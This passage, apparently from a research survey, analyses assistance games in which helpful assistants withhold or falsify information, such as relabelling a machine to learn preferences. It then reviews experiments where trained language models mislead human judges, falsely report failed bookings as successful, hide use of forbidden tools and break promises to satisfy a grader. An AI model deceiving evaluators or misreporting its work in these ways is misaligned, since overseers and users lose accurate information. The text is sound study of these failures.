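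Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by defining interference for policies as well as for actions. At the action level, the human knows only that the assistant removed some versions, perhaps at random, so they learn less from the shorter list than from the full one. At the policy level, the human knows the rule the assistant follows. If the assistant filters for compatibility, the human can learn which versions will work from the filtered list but not from the full one. The filtered list still omits whether the incompatible versions are available, so neither list could be generated from the other.

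A policy interferes at the policy level if the agent could follow another policy that has the same effects on the world and on reward but gives strictly more information to a human who knows which policy the agent follows. This definition can also cover physical actions. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, visibly trying the handle would show the human that it is locked, so not trying it can count as interference.

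Theorem 4.7 states that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere at the policy level. The proof again replaces behaviour with more informative behaviour. But a game can have infinitely many policies, so the replacements might never end. Emmons and colleagues therefore choose an optimal policy that leaves the human with the least average uncertainty about the world. They show that such a policy exists and that no policy with the same effects can be more informative.

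Theorem 4.5 gives another way to make filtering unnecessary. If the assistant has a free channel with enough room for everything it has observed, some optimal pair involves no interfering actions. In the example, the assistant would show the full list and add a message saying which versions are compatible.

These guarantees hold only if everyone involved shares the reward. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game with an attacker, in which an AI that wants to help the defender learns the defender's type and can announce it publicly. The AI's presence lowers the defender's average payoff. The AI could avoid this loss by staying silent, but it would have to commit to silence before learning the type, because once it knows the type it has a reason to speak.

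### Altering a choice to learn what the human wants

An assistant may also interfere because it needs information from the human. Emmons and colleagues imagine a human choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. Each machine is built either for graphics processors (GPUs) or for ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by Intel or AMD. The human cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the human.

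Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines, one from each brand. The human gets 1 for picking their preferred brand, and the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if right and 0 if wrong. If the assistant shows the machines as they are, the human picks their favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about their preference on GPUs. The assistant then guesses right half the time if either preference is equally likely, so the average total is 1 + 5 = 6.

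The assistant can instead make one of the CPU machines look like a GPU machine. The human's choice then reveals the preference that matters for the later choice, which earns the full 10. The human gets their preferred brand only half the time, by chance, so the average total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

The assistant has no private information here, so by Theorem 4.2 an optimal pair without interference must exist. In one such pair, the human uses a code, picking the first machine if they prefer GPUs and the second if they prefer CPUs, whatever the brands. This also earns 10.5, but nobody would do it without an agreement. If the human instead picks what they like best, which Emmons and colleagues call acting naively, every optimal pair requires the assistant to interfere at both the action and the policy level.

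If the human and the assistant can communicate freely with each other, the assistant doesn't need to withhold information (Theorem 5.3), because it can ask the human questions instead. But Emmons and colleagues argue that asking becomes a burden when the assistant has many decisions to make.

This case is harder to defend than the filtered list because the assistant shows the human something false, and a human who doesn't know the policy will believe it. This can be deception under Ward and colleagues' intentional definition, even though the assistant acts entirely for the human's benefit. The trick also works only if the assistant is right about how the human chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot should conclude from a human's action depends on the human's entire policy. If the human in fact picked the machine with the shorter queue, the assistant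 would have told a falsehood and learned nothing.

### Sparing an error-prone human

The third incentive comes from human error and can arise even when neither player has private information. For example, a human has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the human the full manual, which reveals which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, which reveals only which is better. The human chooses by the Boltzmann rule, so they make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value.

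With the summary, the human expects the better flag to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. At β = 1, their average reward is

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

With the manual, they choose between 7 and 0 half the time and between 1 and 0 the other half:

½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.50 + 0.37 ≈ 3.86

The human picks the wrong flag about 2% of the time with the summary. With the manual, they almost never do so when 7 is at stake, but they do 27% of the time when only 1 is at stake. These extra small mistakes lose more reward than the human gains by avoiding large ones. By rescaling the rewards, Emmons and colleagues construct, for every β, a game in which the assistant has to interfere.

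The paper explains the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but its calculation doesn't include length. A two-word note giving the exact values would do as badly as the manual. The summary does better because it keeps the human from seeing how little some of their choices matter.

The result also depends on how error-prone the human is:

| β | Average reward with summary | Average reward with manual |
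|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.26 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.997 |

The manual is better below a β of about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently error-prone human, extra information never hurts. When β is close to zero, the human gains from information in proportion to how widely the options' values appear to differ, and information can only increase that spread on average. For a sufficiently reliable human, they prove that it is better to withhold information about how much better the best option is. (The printed statement of this second result has the inequality the wrong way round, as its proof makes clear.)

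So, oddly, the more careful person is the one who benefits from the summary. The benefit never exceeds about 0.09 in this example, while showing the summary to someone with a β of 0.25 loses 0.34. An assistant that is unsure of β therefore risks losing more by withholding the manual than it could gain.

### The product-choice experiment

Emmons and colleagues used a simulation to study how the amount of private information and the human's reliability affect the case for interference. The human chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum to both players. The human sees only the first attribute. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and can hide products from the human, but it can't say anything. The human then chooses among the remaining products by the Boltzmann rule, based on the first attribute.

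The researchers compared assistants that always hide the same number of products, from none to four. They estimated the average reward from 30,000 simulated games per setting. The best such assistant hides the products with the lowest second attribute, counting any second attribute it hasn't seen as 0.5. Hiding a product steers the human away from a poor second attribute, but it also prevents the human from using what they knew about that product.

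The first experiment let the assistant see the second attribute of two products and varied β, which sets how reliably the human chooses the better product, from 0.01 to 100. At β = 0.01 the human chooses almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four products, leaving only one to choose. As β rose, hiding many products began to lower the reward, and the best policy was to hide only some. The second experiment varied how many second attributes the assistant saw. When it saw none, each additional hidden product lowered the reward. As it saw more, the best number of products to hide increased, up to a point.

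The game is simple enough to calculate the extreme cases exactly. Here a random human picks any visible product with equal probability, and a reliable human always picks the visible product with the highest first attribute:

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant sees 2 | Reliable human, assistant sees 0 | Reliable human, assistant sees 2 | Reliable human, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
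| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An assistant that sees two attributes gains only about 0.02 by hiding one product from a reliable human, and hiding more than two does harm. Even an assistant that sees all five should leave the human two or three products to choose from, because it knows only half of what makes a product good.

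This simulation uses a formula in place of a human, but an experiment with real people suggests that narrowing people's choices can help them. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they put out a spreading forest fire one square at a time. An AI scored the burning squares, and players could choose only among those that scored within a set distance of the best. At the distance that worked best, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2% better than the AI alone.

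The experiment used one toy game, and the system restricted players' actions but kept the excluded squares visible in faded colours. The results support the idea that people and an AI can combine their knowledge through a shortlist, but they also suggest that the assistant can often provide one without hiding anything.

### Whether people can know the policy

Calibration depends on the human knowing the assistant's policy or having a calibrated prior over policies, and a real user is unlikely to have either. Users cannot work out what an ideal assistant would do, because finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, which means no efficient method exists. Even if they could, a real assistant will not follow the ideal policy.

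People also tend not to draw the right conclusions from what others leave out. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders did not share the receivers' goals, but a user who reads a filtered list also needs to ask why something is missing.

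The filtered list still leads such a user to the right version. But they will wrongly believe the other versions are unavailable, and may repeat this to a colleague whose machine could run one of them. The reward in the example covers only one installation, so it leaves out this harm.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that can act, switch itself off or wait for the human's approval. If the human and the assistant both play optimally, better observations never lower their shared payoff. The paper proves that better observations can lower it if the human does not reason about the assistant's policy and so ignores what its decision to wait reveals.

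Suppose an assistant asks for approval to run a clean-up script only after checking that the script works on the user's system. It still has to ask, because only the user knows whether they have finished with the files. Now suppose the user learns that such scripts usually crash on their version of the system. If they don't consider that the assistant has checked this one, they will refuse a script that works. The assistant would then do better to withhold this fact, even though it is true and relevant. Garber and colleagues consider such a user realistic, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about each other.

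Practice might help the human learn how the assistant decides what to withhold. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms by which a human and an assistant, over many rounds, can approach a set fraction of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. However, in that model only the human has private information, and the assistant has to learn about it from the human's actions alone. The results therefore don't cover a human learning how an assistant chooses what to withhold.

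### What communication costs

The theorems showing that interference is unnecessary assume that messages are free and that the other player understands them. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that real messages take time and effort to read and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other, so they expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text.

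If reading a message about compatibility reduces the human's reward by any amount c, filtering the list of CUDA versions is better than showing the full list with a message. The full list with a message is worth 1 − c, while the filtered list is still worth 1. In the product game, sending a message can still be better than hiding products. If the assistant sees all five second attributes and tells the human what they are, a reliable human who adds up both attributes earns 1.48 on average, against 1.42 when the assistant hides two or three products. The message is therefore worth sending if reading it reduces the human's reward by less than about 0.06.

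Economists have also found that full disclosure is not always best. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a well-meaning adviser and a reader who finds information hard to process. Full disclosure is guaranteed to be best only if the decision involves a single issue. With several issues, the adviser can improve the decision by leaving some things out, so that the reader pays attention to the rest. The adviser cares about the quality of the decision but not about the reader's effort, so the two do not fully share a goal. In the model in UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, the adviser does best to withhold information about extreme situations, where the right decision matters most. People would also be most likely to object to withholding in those situations if they found out.

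Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For the CUDA list, the assistant could state in one line that it leaves out incompatible versions, and offer an option to show them. The human could read this in a moment and would learn the assistant's policy, which they need for calibrated beliefs. Disclosure would not work for the altered choice between machines. A human who knew that the GPU label was false would go back to choosing by brand, so the assistant would have to ask about GPUs instead.

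## Evidence from trained language models

In the simulations described so far, a formula stood in for the human, so the researchers could calculate every quantity in the theory. Experiments on language models have to measure these quantities, and three are hard to measure: how good the work really was, how good the evaluator thought it was, and how well the best policy would have done. Most studies measure at most the first two, and compare the trained model with the same model before training or with one trained differently, rather than with the best policy. The lemma about the two failures still applies to these comparisons, as long as the trained model has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the model it is compared with.

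### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that Lang and colleagues consider most closely related to their theory. Wen's team used a reward model to train one language model, which answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They trained another, which wrote Python programs, by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model, before and after this training.

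The 35 people who judged answers could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and they had only three minutes. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests, but could not see the benchmark's tests. In both tasks, the researchers knew which outputs were correct. For the question-answering task, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of this kind of answer. The other was more general and was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

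| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up doing worse than guessing. The false positive rate covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise cannot be explained by a change in which problems the model got wrong.

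To put these results in the theory's terms, suppose a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and approval means that the evaluator is certain the output is correct. The approval rate is then J_obs, the correctness rate is J and the evaluators' error rate is E+ plus E-. If training did not change J, E+ rose by half the sum of the rises in the approval and error rates. For programs, this is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 percentage points. For questions, it is about 11 points with the task-specific reward and 8 with the general one. All three trained models therefore show deceptive inflation relative to the models before training.

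The evaluators rated their confidence in each output on a stepped scale from 0% to 100%, which comes close to measuring their beliefs. But the payment scheme discouraged them from answering 50%, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the answers as probabilities.

The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and carefully selected quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

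In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself, which is closer to the theory's reference policy. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model's explanations often left evaluators unsure, because the reward did nothing to improve them. The models trained by RLHF got more approval than these models but were less correct, so by the lemma they show at least one of the two failures.

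### What the model and the judge could see

The theory assumes that the agent sees everything and the human sees only part. The question-answering experiment did not meet this condition. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained, so the model usually had to guess. The reward models did not receive the passage, so the reward could depend only on how convincing the argument sounded.

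The critics' full article on ICLR Blogposts describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with the general reward. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve, but may not be the only reason for the original result. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other two settings.

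In a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who have no time to check it. They added that many training systems shorten long texts.

This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of the theory, since a judge who sees an argument without the passage is a partial observer. It is a weaker defence of the paper's claim to have used an ordinary RLHF pipeline. A model that cannot see the passage also has little accuracy to lose, so the experiment doesn't show that training favours a persuasive wrong answer over a right one that the model could have found. This objection applies less to the programming result, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which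 may have encouraged the model to write dense programs.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied people who rate a shopping assistant before they know whether its advice was good. The assistant sees the features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them before buying one or none. The customer's true utility is 0 if they buy nothing, −1 if the product lacks a feature they need, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

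The researchers trained several assistants on ratings from a language model that played the customer. Some of these ratings came straight after the conversation. For others, a second step simulated the purchase and showed the customer part of the outcome before they gave their rating. The researchers call this partial hindsight. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, trained against a reward model:

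| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, as the theory predicts. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. If we treat satisfaction and utility as being on the same scale, the identity J_obs − J = E+ − E- implies an average overestimation error of at least 0.97 + 0.71 = 1.68. This figure is rough because the researchers rescaled a five-point rating to match the range of the utility.

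Hindsight changes what the evaluator sees, whereas belief modelling tries to correct for what the evaluator missed. Hindsight helps only if the assistant's message cannot influence the simulated outcome. If the simulator were given the false claim about 8K resolution and treated it as true, the customer would see a successful purchase and the claim would still get a good rating.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead the evaluator has to see. If they see the first N steps after the conversation correctly, what they miss can change the difference in return between two conversations by at most

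γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 at N = 0, about 1.1 at N = 20 and about 0.05 at N = 50. Hindsight therefore suits advice whose consequences soon become clear, and would help less with, for example, financial advice that fails after ten years.

The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether the product they had bought met their requirements, then rated the assistant again and decided whether to keep the product.

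| Feedback used in training | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Share who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

This is the clearest evidence of overestimation in real people, because the same people rated the same advice twice. Their first ratings of the two assistants were almost equal, although one assistant was much worse. The study is therefore clearer evidence of inflating behaviour than of deceptive inflation, which also requires a higher apparent value than the reference.

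### Failures and shortcuts the evaluator cannot see

A chatbot that uses software tools is like the terminal agent in Example A, except that it also describes its own work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a chatbot that tries to book tickets for a user. The booking tool always returns an error that the user cannot see. The researchers trained the chatbot on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by a language model.

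Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved acceptably in this task. Users tended to give negative feedback when it mentioned an error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers measured user satisfaction and how often the chatbot lied, both before and after training. They did not score the chatbot's true value, but they knew every booking had failed. This result supports the theory's account of overestimation, although Lang and colleagues' formal model leaves out agents that report their own results.

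When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often discouraged users from making them.

In another of their results, often cited alongside this one, a chatbot in simulated therapy conversations learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it, even when such users made up just 2% of the total. This resembles the theory's predictions but has a different cause. These users can read all the advice, and their feedback is bad because they like harmful advice, not because they lack information.

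Li and colleagues tested agents that could search for information but also had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the final answer regardless of how the agent found it.

| Model | Forbidden use before training | Forbidden use after training | Undisclosed use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 7.4% |
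| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 5.2% |

Use of the tool counts as undisclosed if the agent presented what it found with the tool as an ordinary search result. The near-universal use of the tool shows that the agents ignored a rule that the reward did not enforce. Only the undisclosed cases, 5–15%, show agents giving a false account of what they did. The experiment had no human evaluator, so it did not measure what anyone believed.

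Li and colleagues' results do not support their claim that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks. In role-playing tasks where an agent had a mistake or a bad motive to hide, the deception rate rose after training from 88% to 93% for Gemma, but fell from 81% to 77% for the smaller Qwen model and from 69% to 31% for the larger one. In a shopping task, the agents used forbidden tools less often after training, but still about once per episode.

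The researchers then penalised the agents for any deception that their monitor found and a separate model confirmed. Use of the forbidden tool in the search task fell to 0.0% for all three models. They answered 38–47% of questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16–33% before any training and 0% after training on outcomes alone. Deception in the role-playing tasks fell to 6–9%.

However, the more honest role-playing agents got lower scores from the reward model than agents trained without a monitor. For Gemma, the average score was −0.15, compared with 1.80 without a monitor. A developer who looked only at these scores would have preferred the deceptive agent.

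### Penalising false beliefs

Instead of penalising particular acts, a developer can penalise the agent for leaving someone with false beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this in a task where a seller persuades a buyer to visit a house. The seller knows the house's features, while the buyer has to ask about them. Language models play both parts, and the researchers obtain the buyer's beliefs about each feature before and after the conversation. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

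(distance from the truth after − distance before) / number of the seller's messages

Suppose the buyer starts by giving each of five features a probability of one half, so the buyer's beliefs are a total distance of 2.5 from the truth. After five messages, the buyer is certain about all five features but wrong about two. The distance is now 2, so belief misalignment is (2 − 2.5)/5 = −0.1. The seller has caused two false beliefs, but by this measure the buyer is better informed overall.

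Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations across four kinds of task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.74 with the next best measure, which recorded only how far the listener's beliefs moved.

The researchers then trained sellers in several ways:

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment, rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B with standard instruction training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
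| Llama 8B fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B trained with a penalty for belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Llama 70B told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The penalty reduced belief misalignment by 78% compared with the standard model. It also lowered the task reward by about a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe the effect on task performance as small. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction in belief misalignment with almost no loss of task reward. The task reward reflects the seller's goal, so a lower reward is not necessarily worse for the buyer.

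If the scores were rescaled linearly, 0.5 means the conversation left the buyer as far from the truth as before, and 0.11 means it brought them much closer. Most of the models that the researchers tested without special instructions scored below 0.5, so they would have informed their listeners more than they misled them.

This study measures a listener's beliefs more directly than the others do, but the listener is a language model and the beliefs concern features of a house, not the value of the agent's work. Unlike the incentive in the theory, the penalty discourages every kind of false belief, including excessive pessimism, whereas training on ratings discourages only the mistakes that make the agent look worse. The trainer also has to know the true features of the house to calculate the penalty, while Li and colleagues' monitor needs only the record of what the agent did.

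### Rewarding a claim that nobody can check

A program that grades answers can also leave some claims unchecked, and its rewards are known exactly. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether Python functions were correct or buggy. A model that called a function buggy had to supply an input that made the function fail, and it earned a reward of r if the input did so. Calling a function correct always earned b, because the grader did not check this claim.

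If the function is buggy and the model finds a working input with probability p, the honest answer earns pr on average and the false one earns b. For one coding model, p was 0.735 before training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b for the honest answer to earn as much as the false one. The agent in Example B faces a similar choice between a silent log, which always looks fairly good, and a verbose installation, which looks better if it succeeds but may fail.

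The researchers tested this threshold in seven conditions, including some with logic problems and school mathematics. They counted honesty as having collapsed if the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Honesty did not collapse in any run with pr above b. It collapsed in many runs below the threshold, but in others the model learned to find working inputs quickly enough to stay honest. This supports the theory's claim that training follows the rewards for what the grader can see. Since the researchers chose those rewards, the result provides no evidence about how people judge what they can't see.

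### How closely the experiments match the theory

| Study | What the evaluator could not see or check | Reference | Evaluator's judgement | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Parts of the passage, for lack of time, or the benchmark's tests | Before training, and trained on correctness | Real people's approval and confidence | Measured |
| Liang and colleagues | Product features and the outcome | Trained with hindsight | Real people's ratings | Measured |
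| Williams and colleagues, booking task | The failed tool call | Before training | Simulated users' ratings | Known failure, not scored |
| Li and colleagues, search task | Use of the forbidden tool | Before training | Reward for the final answer | Correct answers without the tool |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Features of the house | Other trained models | Simulated buyer's beliefs | Seller's reward only |
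| Bottman and Oblomkov | Whether a function is really correct | Other reward levels | Programmed reward | Measured |

Of the six studies, only those by Wen and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues compare real people's judgements with true performance. None of the six uses a policy known to be the best available, so none measures deceptive inflation exactly as Lang and colleagues define it for training. They also don't obtain the probabilities a real person assigns to the different things that might have happened, which a belief-aware learner would need.

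### Little evidence of overjustification

There is little evidence for overjustification. Demonstrating it requires showing that people underrated the agent's work less than before and that the agent's true performance fell, and none of these studies shows both.

Padding may be an example of overjustification or deceptive inflation. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, wrote longer, lower-quality answers. The extra text would be overjustification if it corrected readers' unjustified doubts, and deceptive inflation if it made poor answers look better than they were. The length of the answers does not show which happened.

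Wen and colleagues' own results do not help much. If we again assume that correctness did not change, the average underestimation error fell by only about 1 percentage point with the general reward, rose by about 5 points with the task-specific reward, and did not change for programs.

Bottman and Oblomkov found something that looks more like needless proof. When they raised the reward for finding a bug until pr was three times b, two coding models labelled only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct. An overjustifying agent gets a better rating for its proof, but these models gained nothing by calling correct functions buggy, since no input could prove a bug that did not exist. The researchers attribute the result to a side effect of training on the buggy functions, which pushed the models towards calling every function buggy.

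The conditions for overjustification seem to exist. The question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness often left people unsure, so it could have earned more approval by explaining its answers better. A direct test could give such explanations a drawback and check whether training produces more of them than people would want if they could see everything.

### Models that side with their grader

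The studies so far do not show whether a model pursues good ratings or has just learned habits that earn them. The difference matters for predicting how the model will behave in new situations.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences. The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

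| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The models' beliefs about the grader changed their behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points later. In a set of coding tests, the late version also tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more than the early version did, though the size of the difference varied between tests. These versions had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves.

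The experiment suggests that continued training can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about what a grader wants, as well as on habits that earned rewards in the past. It does not test deceptive inflation, because it did not compare the quality of the models' work with an evaluator's impression of it. The invented documents described what the grader rewards, not what it can see, so the results don't show whether such a model would also exploit a grader's blind spot that it had only read about.
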